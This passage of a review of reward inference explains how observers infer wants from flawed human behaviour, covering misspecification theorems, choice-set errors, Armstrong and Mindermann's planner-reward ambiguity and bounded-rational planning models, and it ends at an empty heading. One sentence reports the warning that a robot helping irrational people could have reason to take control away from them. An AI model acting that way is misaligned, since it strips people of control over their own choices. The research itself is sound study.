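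Knowing one of the two numbers wouldn't prevent this mistake. An observer who knew the true cost of 89.5 would infer a benefit of 98.9 instead of 100, and at the correct rate the course would again seem to be worth about −0.5. But the theorem applies to observers who consider every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling some out in advance might avoid the problem, if the true one remains.

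They also considered agents whose choice probabilities are always close to what the model predicts. A model is robust to perturbation if a small enough difference in these probabilities guarantees a small error in the inferred reward. No model in which choice probabilities change smoothly with rewards has this property. At β = 1, someone who likes tea 0.001 more than coffee should choose tea 50.025% of the time. If they choose it 49.975% of the time, the observer will infer that they prefer coffee.

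On Skalse and Abate's scale, this is the largest possible error because the order of the two drinks is reversed. But the person is almost indifferent, so serving them coffee would hardly matter. The scale doesn't measure how strongly someone prefers one thing to another, so the result is more worrying for an observer who wants the exact ranking than for one who only wants to avoid serious mistakes. The mistake about the smoker is different because quitting could matter a great deal to her.

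### When a better model gives a better answer

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also found a worst case in which a tiny bias causes a large error, but it required placing the bias at exactly the acts the observer happened to see. Under two conditions, they proved that the error can't be out of proportion to the fault in the model:

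expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the model and the person

The divergence measures how much the model's choice probabilities differ from the person's, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving it halves the upper limit on the error. The number c comes from one of the two conditions, strong log-concavity. Roughly, as one thing becomes more valuable to a person, an act that has become less likely must not become more likely again. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate even better shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. The closer a model comes to breaking this rule, the smaller c is and the weaker the guarantee. The other condition is that a single reward function fits the data best.

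Hong and colleagues ran simulations on grids where an agent could stop at a nearby reward or continue past lava to a better one. Some agents were short-sighted and others underestimated how often they would slip. The researchers also used Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad, with agents that misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning to play. In each case, more accurate models of the agent's behaviour led to smaller errors in the inferred reward.

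This result doesn't help with the smoker. The divergence compares her behaviour with what the model predicts given her true wants. If smoking is really worth −2 to her and β is 4.4, the noisy-rational model predicts that she will smoke about once in eighteen years. It matches her actual behaviour only when the observer gives it the wrong reward function. Given the right one, the model predicts her behaviour badly, so the upper limit on the error is large. The observer also couldn't calculate this limit without already knowing what she wants.

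Skalse and Abate also criticised the conditions. Many reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and Hong and colleagues didn't establish how often strong log-concavity holds in practice. They gave a simple navigation problem in which it fails. The two sets of results are consistent, because one describes the worst case and the other describes the average result under favourable conditions. An observer with evidence that those conditions hold can expect a better model of the person to help.

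### Options the agent never had

The observer can also be wrong about which options the agent was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper bag with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both bags will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

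Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the expensive bag is worth 2 more or 2 less to the shopper. With β = 1, one purchase raises the probability that it is worth more to 88%, and three purchases raise it to 99.8%. The correct figure is still 50%, because a shopper who sees only that bag reveals nothing by choosing it. The shopper may be perfectly rational, so a better model of human reasoning wouldn't correct this mistake unless it included what people notice.

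Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes through grids with patches of lava. They measured the robot's regret, which is how much worse it did, by the person's true reward function, than if it had known the person's real options. Negative regret means that the robot's mistake about those options helped.

| The robot's mistake | Could the person choose the best route? | Average regret |
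|---|---|---|
| It left out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| It added some imaginary options | Yes | −0.04 |
| It did both | Yes | −0.001 |
| It added some imaginary options | No | 0.228 |
| It did both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. But regret reached 24.7 in one case in the last row, where the robot can end up believing the opposite of the truth. In one example, the person had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot didn't know about the other bad route and thought the person had turned down several routes that were shorter and had less lava, so it concluded that the person preferred long routes with lava.

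Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options instead of too few, which makes this worst case less likely. That is sensible if the observer has to guess, but it doesn't prevent the mistake about the peanuts. The observer could prevent that mistake by asking the shopper whether they saw the cheaper bag.

An observer may also lack information that the agent had. A doctor might withhold a drug for low blood pressure because the patient looks confused, while the hospital's records contain only blood pressure and test results. Someone inferring the doctor's priorities from those records could conclude that the doctor cared too little about treating low blood pressure. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how much missing information could explain such decisions, and tests it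 on a cancer treatment simulator and intensive care records.

### Do human data support the simulations?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models of behaviour. The differences also have practical effects. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) cites work by Carroll and colleagues in which AI agents trained only with other AI agents performed poorly alongside people, especially in cooperative tasks.

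It is harder to show that these differences lead to wrong conclusions about what people want, because researchers rarely know the right answer. Games avoid this problem, since the rules set the goal. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer had to infer where the landing pad was. Assuming nearly perfect play produced the largest errors, and the errors shrank as the assumed player became more like the real ones.

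This agrees with the simulations, but it is a fairly easy test. Hong and colleagues improved the observer's model by mixing in more and more of the program that imitated the players, so the model was bound to describe them correctly in the end. A psychologist who adds present bias to a model of a smoker can't be sure of ending up with a correct model. The observer also had to find only one number, the position of the pad, whereas a person's wants may involve many things that nobody has thought to include.

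Recent work offers other approaches. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes observing people on tasks where researchers know the reward, then learning directly how people's behaviour relates to what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) criticises earlier methods for assuming that a person's policy never changes, which is false of someone learning a new game.

Another approach is to change how people choose so that the model fits them better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained some participants to compare pieces of behaviour by the total reward collected, and others by how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. Participants' choices moved towards the rule they had learned. This suggests that developers could make feedback easier to interpret by training the people they pay to provide it. The approach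 is less useful for inferring what people want from their everyday choices, which they make without that training.

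## Can behaviour reveal both what an agent wants and how it errs?

Since assuming the wrong bias can be so misleading, an observer might prefer to assume no particular bias and infer a person's wants and errors together. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't identify either, even if the observer knows the person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation. The observer has to work out which planner p and reward function R produced π.

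### The theorem and its proof

For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so R fits the behaviour. The earlier proof that any behaviour can look rational used a perfect planner and chose the reward function to match, whereas this proof works for any reward function because p's output doesn't depend on it.

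Researchers already knew of two milder problems. First, behaviour can't show whether every reward has been doubled, but this is harmless because the same acts remain best. Second, behaviour in only a few settings may fit several reward functions, but observing more settings can narrow these down. More observation doesn't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because π already covers every situation.

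### Five explanations of one walker

The woman in the earlier example values walking to work at 0.8 and taking the bus at 0.2 on dry days. On wet days, she values them at −0.4 and 0.1. She never checks the weather and plans as if every day were dry, so she always walks, which is all the observer sees.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" explanations, which an observer can construct for any policy:

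1. She wants nothing. Every act has a reward of 0, and she follows the fixed rule "always walk".
2. She perfectly pursues whatever she does. Walking has a reward of 1 and the bus 0, and she always picks the act with the highest reward.
3. She perfectly fails at the opposite. Walking has a reward of −1 and the bus 0, and she always picks the act with the lowest reward.

The observer can also reverse the correct explanation, so that walking is worth −0.8 and the bus −0.2 on dry days, and walking is worth 0.4 and the bus −0.1 on wet days. If the agent treats every day as dry and picks the worst option, she always walks. The same reversal works for any agent. Suppose planner p turns reward function R into behaviour π, and −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so every explanation has a reversed version that makes the same predictions.

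All five explanations predict that she will walk tomorrow. They disagree about how someone who wanted to help her should send her to work.

| Explanation | Best for her when dry | Best for her when wet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: she ignores the weather | Walk | Bus |
| Reversed: she ignores the weather and picks the worst option | Bus | Walk |
| She wants nothing | Either | Either |
| She perfectly pursues walking | Walk | Walk |
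| She perfectly fails to take the bus | Bus | Bus |

### How costly could a mistake be?

Suppose that rewards range from −1 to 1, so the worst possible choice of transport gives her 2 less than the best. If a helper sends her on foot with probability *q*, her expected loss is 2*q* if the bus was worth 1 and walking −1, and 2(1 − *q*) if it was the other way round. These losses add up to 2, so at least one of them must be 1 or more.

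Armstrong and Mindermann take from Tom Everitt and colleagues the general result that, whatever policy a helper follows, there is a reward function for which the helper's regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. The reasoning is the same as in the example. A policy's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one of them must be half that gap or more. This is a worst case, and a helper who thinks people rarely want the opposite of what they pursue can expect to do much better, but observed behaviour can't justify that belief.

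The choice of explanation also affects what counts as manipulation. If an advertisement gets people to buy a product, they may have wanted it, or the advertisement may have made them choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a system overrides people's wants when it puts them in a situation where their policy leads to high regret. But that regret depends on the reward function the observer attributes to them. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that a robot trying to give irrational people what they want could have a reason to take control away from them.

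### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the policy by running one on the other. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
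2. A programmer can turn a program for the policy into any of the three degenerate explanations by adding a few instructions.
3. The degenerate explanations are therefore almost as short as any explanation can be.

The reversed explanation is also about as short as the correct one, since the programmer only has to add two minus signs.

In the walker's case, preferring simpler explanations would lead the observer to the wrong answer, because "always walk" is a very short program, while the correct explanation has to specify four rewards and a mistaken assumption about the weather.

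It is less clear that this happens with a real person. The three steps show that the degenerate explanations are very simple, but not that the intended one is more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture. One of their reasons is that the intended explanation has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, Dan Ariely and his colleagues found that people would pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another is that people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and within them.

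These are good reasons to think that the intended explanation is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If the shortest program for someone's behaviour combines their real wants with their real biases, the intended explanation could be the simplest after all. The degenerate ones would then be slightly longer, because each has to include a program for the same behaviour. The reversed explanation would remain a serious problem, since two minus signs add very little to a program that long. The signs cancel when the explanation is used only to predict behaviour, but they don't cancel for a helper, which uses the reward function without the planner.

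The argument also depends on the programming language. The shortest programs for the same explanation in two languages differ in length by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct explanation, though they would have to know the correct explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the highest number take few instructions. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

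Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still favours "she wants nothing", because that explanation takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but the observer could still meet that requirement by combining them, using a fixed rule in some situations and made-up rewards in the others.

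### What the observer can add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about an agent's wants or planning that observation can't establish. People often agree about one another's wants and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

If the observer assumes that the walker wants something and doesn't systematically choose the worst option, only two of the five explanations remain: she ignores the weather, or she likes walking even in the rain.

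To choose between these explanations, the observer could look for an easy case. Suppose she takes the bus whenever she happens to see rain through the window before she leaves. If she chooses well when she knows it's raining, she prefers the bus in the rain and walks by mistake on other wet days. But the observer is also assuming that seeing the rain beforehand doesn't change what she wants. Otherwise, she might like walking in the rain as long as she didn't see it before leaving.

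She might also come home soaked and say that she should have taken the bus. This is strong evidence in ordinary life, but speaking is behaviour too, so the theorem applies to it. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) gives the example of a dishonest politician, whose speeches we don't take literally. The observer has to assume that people usually mean what they say about their mistakes. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences, and this difference may reveal a bias. The comparison won't reveal a bias that affects both equally.

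Armstrong doesn't think the theorem makes people's wants unknowable. He thinks the practical question is how many normative assumptions an algorithm needs. In his optimistic scenario, programmers label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the algorithm can then make sense of everything people have written about them, from psychology papers to novels. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for this to work. He thinks that the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay is formally very close to a taste, and points out that moral feelings about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust. Even a more intelligent algorithm would then make serious mistakes wherever it had no labels.

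An observer could also look inside the agent. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. If she calls, she may want to win his money and have strong cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. An observer who could read her program would see whether it used her cards or his behaviour to estimate her chances. But the observer would still have to know that a variable called "cards" represented the cards, and a human brain has no labelled variables.

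Economists have a similar problem with noisy choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices don't determine someone's rewards, beliefs and discount rate together without further restrictions. Suppose another commuter checks the weather every morning and then makes a noisy choice between walking and the bus. An observer can learn two numbers from her choices, how often she walks on dry days and how often she walks on wet days. But she has four rewards, one for each way of travelling in each kind of weather, so the observer can't recover them all. If the observer sets both rewards for the bus to zero and knows her beliefs, her discount rate and β, the two numbers determine her two rewards for walking. Conversely, if an observer knows that a player gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise, the observer can sometimes use the player's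 choices to learn about the player's beliefs.

### Inferring wants and biases from a short list

Evans and colleagues restricted the possible errors to random noise, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter could be "naive" and expect to stick to a plan, or "sophisticated" and foresee giving in to temptation. The researchers first treated all values of each unknown, within set limits, as equally likely. They then used Bayes' rule to infer the person's wants, beliefs, discounting and noise together from the route the person took to lunch.

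On one path, the walker headed for a vegetarian café but went into a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to the starting point, so someone who simply wanted a doughnut would have gone there. Under the model, if the walker knew about both branches and they were equally good, either the choices were very noisy or the walker was naive. A naive walker must have liked the café more than the doughnuts to set out for it, but not so much more that the doughnuts were easy to resist.

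In one experiment, 120 people rated explanations of this path or of a longer one that avoided the doughnut shop. They knew that the walker was well informed and had gone to the café before. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the first path and avoiding temptation highest for the second. In another experiment, participants had no background information and wrote their own explanations, 31 for the first path and 40 for the second. Many suggested false beliefs, for example that the walker took the long route to reach a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. For each path, the model's top three kinds of explanation were also the participants' top three, and false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation in both.

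The experiments show that the model's inferences are somewhat like people's. They can't show that either are correct, because the walkers were fictional and had no real preferences to check against. The model's conclusions also depend on its starting assumptions. For example, the 59% probability that the frequent doughnut eater preferred the café rose when Evans and colleagues gave very noisy choices a lower prior probability.

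### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to infer an agent's rewards without listing its biases beforehand. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, then searched for the rewards that would make the network's choices match the agent's. To get around the theorem, they assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks, and they tested two methods that each added a further assumption. In the first, the observer knew the agent's rewards in some tasks and learned the planner from those. In the second, the observer knew no rewards but assumed that the agent was close to optimal. For the second method, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

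They tested both methods on simulated agents in random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were optimal, while others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Including noisy versions of each, there were 12 kinds of agent. The observer received 8,000 policies from each kind. The first method used 7,000 of them, with their rewards, to learn the planner.

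Shah and colleagues scored the inferred rewards by the percentage of the maximum reward that an optimal planner would earn using them. They also rearranged the walls and tested how often each method predicted the agent's moves. Several moves were often equally good, so no method could easily score very high on this test.

| Method | Reward earned, average of 12 agents | Reward earned, optimal agent | Moves predicted, optimal agent |
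|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Both learned, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Both learned, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact calculation instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

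The method with no starting assumption about rationality predicted the optimal agent's moves best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless without the planner it had learned alongside them. The exact calculation predicted only about a quarter of the moves but inferred excellent rewards. The method that predicted best was therefore the worst one for helping the agent.

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the biases helped, but not enough to offset the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. This holds for the agents without noise, for which the exact planner earned between 87% and 99%. With noisy agents it sometimes earned less than 9%, so on average the learned planners did better.

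### Later attempts

The method in *Supervised Reward Inference* learns from tasks with known rewards and needs no model of the planner. It came close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' grids for every kind of agent. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, the method inferred the goal from gestures that only reached towards it. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards, on a scale where 0 means getting no closer to the goal and 1 means reaching it.

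This success needed a lot of labelled data: 1,280 tasks, each with 100 examples of behaviour and 10,000 situations with known rewards. The behaviour also has to be the same kind in training and in use, but someone who makes one kind of mistake in a game may make another when deciding whether to smoke.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* restricts the errors to a single source by modelling drivers who notice only some of the objects on the road. An observer who already knows the rewards has to infer which objects each driver tends to ignore. In a test with 1,000 simulated drivers and 125 trips each, the observer identified a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The potentially more damaging bias was harder to detect because the penalty for hitting a car was ten times the penalty for hitting a cone, so even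 drivers who tended to ignore parked cars usually paid attention when one was in the way.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers agents whose errors come from inexperience, such as someone still finding out which films they like. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which option is best by copying the agent's latest choice. But no method can reliably reveal how much better that option is than the others. If the agent instead eventually chooses Boltzmann-rationally with a known β, the observer can also recover the relative values.

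### When a wrong explanation stops predicting

An observer who expects the walker to go on foot every day will be right as long as nothing changes, whichever of the five explanations they accept. Suppose the walker then installs a phone app that warns her about rain. If she had been ignoring the weather, she will start taking the bus on wet days. The three degenerate explanations, as they stand, predict that she will keep walking.

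If she takes the bus, the observer can reject those three versions but can construct others that fit the new behaviour. The reversed explanation already fits. Under that explanation, she most wants to walk on wet days but habitually picks the worst option, so she takes the bus once she knows about the rain. Its prediction would differ only if she lost that supposed habit, in which case she would walk in the rain and take the bus in the sun.

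An observer who knows what an agent wants, and that it chooses perfectly, may be unable to predict what it will do in new circumstances. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It wants the best average outcome for its patients and knows how well each treatment works. Treatment A succeeds 60% of the time and treatment B 40%, so it prefers A. Doctors then consider using the AI for patients who take a drug that changes their blood pressure. The AI might believe that A would succeed for 80% of these patients and B for 20%, or that A would succeed for 40% and B for 80%. Both sets of beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, including how blood pressure and outcomes varied together under each treatment, but the AI would choose A under the first set and B under the second.

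Bellot and colleagues also worked out when an observer can rule out a choice without knowing the AI's beliefs. This is generally easier if the new condition was already common in the cases the observer saw. If most of the earlier patients naturally had the blood pressure that the drug produces, the AI would have less room to hold surprising beliefs about the rest.

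## Can limited computation be built into the model of the agent?

An observer can't separate what an agent wants from how it errs by behaviour alone, so they have to assume something about how it plans. A noisy-rational agent knows what every option is worth. In a maze, for example, it has in effect solved the whole maze before taking its first step. Most people would plan part of the route, walk a little way and plan again. Researchers have built models of agents that do the same, and whose errors come mostly from ending a search too early.

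### Good enough

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who argued in 1955 and 1956 that people "satisfice", meaning they set a standard for what is good enough and take the first option that meets it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives the example of looking for an apartment. To find the best one, people would have to score every apartment on cost, size and distance from work, and estimate their chances of getting each. Satisficers only have to check one apartment at a time against their standard.

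*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes a satisficer booking a hotel room for a conference. She wants a three-star hotel within five miles that costs less than $150 and serves a continental breakfast. Suppose the first hotel on her list is excellent and costs $100, but is six miles away. The second barely meets her standards at $149, and the third is better and costs $110. She will book the second, because she rejects the first for being a mile too far and never looks at the third. An observer who knows her standards and the order of the list can predict this. An observer who models her as noisily rational can't, because the probability that the Boltzmann formula gives each hotel doesn't depend on the order in which she sees them.

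One criticism of satisficing is that choosing a sensible standard may be as hard as finding the best option. A car buyer whose standard is too low will buy the first car on the lot. That matters to someone who wants to satisfice well, but an observer has to work out what the person's standard is. Any choice meets some standard, so the observer can predict the next choice only by learning the standard from other evidence, such as earlier choices.

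### Searching a little, acting and searching again

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled agents that often plan only part of the way to their goal. The agent repeats these steps:

1. It draws a random search budget, the number of situations it will consider before it stops.
2. It explores situations it could reach, favouring those with a low estimated cost. This is the number of steps needed to get there plus a rough guess at how many would remain.
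3. When it finds the goal or uses up the budget, it adopts the plan that leads to the last situation it considered.
4. It carries out the plan, and searches again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

In the main tests, the number of situations the agent could explore was drawn at random, as the number of successes before the second failure in a series of trials that each succeeded with probability 0.95. This budget averaged 38 situations but was below ten about a tenth of the time. The search is also noisy. The probability of exploring a situation next is proportional to exp(−estimated cost ÷ γ), which applies the Boltzmann formula to search steps instead of actions. With γ at 0.5, an agent choosing between situations with estimated costs of 10 and 11 would explore the lower-cost one first 88% of the time.

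One test problem is a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, and keys that work only once. In a simplified version, the yellow gem lies in the open, the red gem is behind one door and the blue gem is behind two. The agent has one key, and a locked storeroom holds two more. To get the blue gem, the agent should use its key to open the storeroom, take the two keys inside and open both doors.

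But the agent ignores doors when it estimates its distance to the gem, so moving closer to the gem always seems better than going to the storeroom, which is in the other direction. If the search stops early, the last situation it considered is probably just beyond the first door to the blue gem. The agent goes there, using up its key, and plans again. It now faces a second door it has no way to open.

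The observer first considers the three gems equally likely. Suppose an agent with a limited search would open that first door half the time if it wanted the blue gem, and 2% of the time if it wanted either of the others. Once the agent opens the door, the observer is 93% sure that it wants the blue gem, even though the agent can no longer get that gem.

An observer who assumes perfect planning and noisy actions would instead conclude that the agent probably wants the yellow gem. Using the key on that door makes both the blue and the red gem unreachable, so a perfect planner who wanted either would hardly ever do it, say 0.1% of the time. A perfect planner who wanted the yellow gem would lose only a few steps, and might do it by accident 2% of the time. Given these rates, the observer would be 91% sure of this conclusion.

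### Following the plan as it unfolds

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues called their inference method Sequential Inverse Plan Search. The observer begins with many hypotheses, each with a goal and an empty plan. Whenever the agent moves, the observer extends only the plans that have run out, using the same limited search, and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move. When a few hypotheses have most of the weight, it drops unlikely ones and copies likely ones. It can also bring back a discarded goal that the agent now seems to be approaching, or rewrite a plan from the point where the plan stopped matching the agent's path.

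This avoids working out a complete policy for every possible goal in advance. In the maze with gems, the method took 3.3 seconds to start, while a noisy-rational observer took 55 minutes and still hadn't worked out usable policies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also tested a noisy-rational observer that was given the agent's path in advance, which would be impossible in practice, so that it could concentrate on the situations along that path. The table shows how often each observer ranked the right goal first after observing three-quarters of the path.

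| Task | Possible goals | Limited planner | Noisy-rational | Noisy-rational, path known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Maze with gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The method's main advantage here is that it needs far less computation. With the path known beforehand, the noisy-rational observer did better on every task by this stage. After a quarter of the path in the maze, however, it had been right 44% of the time, compared with 74% for the limited planner. The test also favoured the new method, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had generated the imperfect paths with the same agent model that the method uses. When five people supplied the paths instead, the method still ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks.

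Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to judge the agent's goal on ten paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. People's judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of the limited planner and at 0.51 with those of the noisy-rational observer that knew the path. On one path, the agent headed for the blue gem, found that it needed another key, and turned back to fetch it. People then judged that the agent wanted the blue gem, and the limited planner's inference matched theirs. The noisy-rational observer still gave the yellow gem a higher probability, because the Boltzmann formula makes agents fairly likely to undo what they have just done. The sample was small, but a larger study soon followed.

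### Mistaken goals and slips

People also fail because they pursue the wrong goal or carry out their plan incorrectly. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds both kinds of mistake to the limited planner. At each step, the agent may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, or take a random action instead of the one it planned.

In the first experiment, 18 people watched 16 animations of the maze, which paused so they could say which gem the agent wanted. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.87 with the model's inferences. When an agent locked itself out, people recognised its goal as soon as it opened the wrong door, and the model inferred it at the same point. The noisy-rational model's estimate instead shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

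In the second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The correlation for 27 people was 0.86. In one animation the agent built "paer" and later corrected it to "pear". People guessed "pear" as soon as the misspelt tower was complete. The noisy-rational model favoured words such as "reap", because turning "paer" into "reap" takes four moves and turning it into "pear" takes six.

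Alanqary and colleagues compared the full model with versions that each lacked one kind of mistake. The full model agreed best with people overall in both experiments, but in the maze, models that allowed only for slips did slightly better on paths where the agent had only slipped. With the blocks, the noisy-rational model did surprisingly well on planning mistakes, probably because the agent could correct them in a move or two, which made them look like slips. Modelling limited search therefore matters most when a bad plan has lasting consequences.

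The researchers designed the paths, so the results are evidence about how people interpret mistakes, not about how often agents make them. People also seem to infer goals without fully understanding what went wrong. In the blocks experiment, participants noticed 70% of the mistakes when asked, but correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

### Estimating how long an agent thinks

An observer can't see how far ahead someone has searched, but can estimate it from the problems they get wrong. Suppose a chess player finds 95% of the wins that are two moves ahead, 60% of those three moves ahead and 10% of those four moves ahead. If the player finds every win that the search reaches, the search went exactly two moves deep on 35% of turns, exactly three on 50%, and at least four on 10%. The Boltzmann formula can't reproduce this pattern with a single β, because difficulty doesn't appear in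 the formula. If the winning moves have the same value in every position, and so do the alternatives, it gives the same success rate at all three depths.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) presents a general method for estimating how much computation agents use. The observer assumes a search procedure, then estimates how often each group of agents uses each computation budget, choosing the estimates that make the observed behaviour most probable. Running a separate search for every possible budget would take too long, so the method uses "anytime" algorithms, which can give a provisional answer whenever they stop. A single twenty-step search therefore also gives the answers for every shorter search.

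The method worked very well on simulated agents in mazes. It recovered their search budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of their moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. But these agents searched exactly as the observer assumed. With human chess players, the method predicted 44.2% of moves, only slightly more than the 43.6% for a model that gave every player the same search budget and the 42.1% for a program that imitated human moves without searching.

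The estimated budgets are more interesting than these small gains. They were larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents, and in games with more time, although the method had no information about which groups ought to think longer. A larger budget doesn't prove that a player thought longer, because a strong player may search more cleverly in the same time. The larger budgets in games with more time are better evidence of longer thinking, since extra time lets players think more without making them more skilful.

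Jacob and colleagues also studied a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. A speaker who thinks about the listener may call a purple "blue" if one of the other colours is a more typical purple. Using their method, they inferred that the least successful pairs never reasoned this way and that more successful pairs sometimes did. But allowing for this reasoning improved predictions of which colour the speaker meant only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

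Knowing how much computation an agent can do can also help an observer work out what it wants. In one of Jacob and colleagues' examples, an agent goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find, but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one is complicated. It probably still prefers the orange star and has missed the route, so a hint about the first turn would help. The observer has to assume that the agent doesn't simply like the orange star less when the route is complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that assumptions of this kind are unavoidable.

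### Are errors the best use of limited thought?

A search budget describes how much an agent thinks but doesn't explain why it stops there. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that people's ways of thinking make roughly the best use of limited time and mental capacity. Of all the methods a brain can carry out, the best is the one that maximises

expected value of the resulting choice − expected cost of the thinking

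Ortega and Braun's formula for the cost of deliberation is one way to fill in the second term. Lieder and Griffiths recommend a more general procedure:

1. Specify the problem that people have to solve.
2. List the mental operations they might use and what each one costs.
3. Work out which method makes the best trade-off.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the assumptions if the predictions are wrong.

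For example, suppose one of two lights comes on in each round of a game, the left one 70% of the time, and players win a prize for guessing which. Always guessing left would win 70% of rounds. But people in such experiments often guess left only about 70% of the time, which wins 58%. Vul and colleagues, whose analysis Lieder and Griffiths describe, explained this by supposing that people imagine a few rounds and guess the light that comes on more often in them. The table shows what happens if imagining a round takes one second.

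| Rounds imagined | Guesses "left" | Prizes per hour if a guess takes 10 seconds | Prizes per hour if a guess takes 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 180 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 190 | 20.7 |
| 3 | 78% | 170 | 21.4 |
| 7 | 87% | 138 | 21.9 |
| 9 | 90% | 125 | 21.8 |

When guesses are quick, imagining a single round is best, and this leads to the pattern that looked irrational. When guesses are slow, imagining seven rounds is best. People should also think more when more is at stake, and experimenters have found that people choose the better option more often as the prizes grow.

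The last column also shows a limit on how precisely the theory can predict. Imagining nine rounds earns almost as much as imagining seven, so neither experience nor evolution would push people strongly towards seven. Lieder and Griffiths accept that people need not use the best method when many other methods do nearly as well, or when the situation is new to them.

### Can some cost explain any error?

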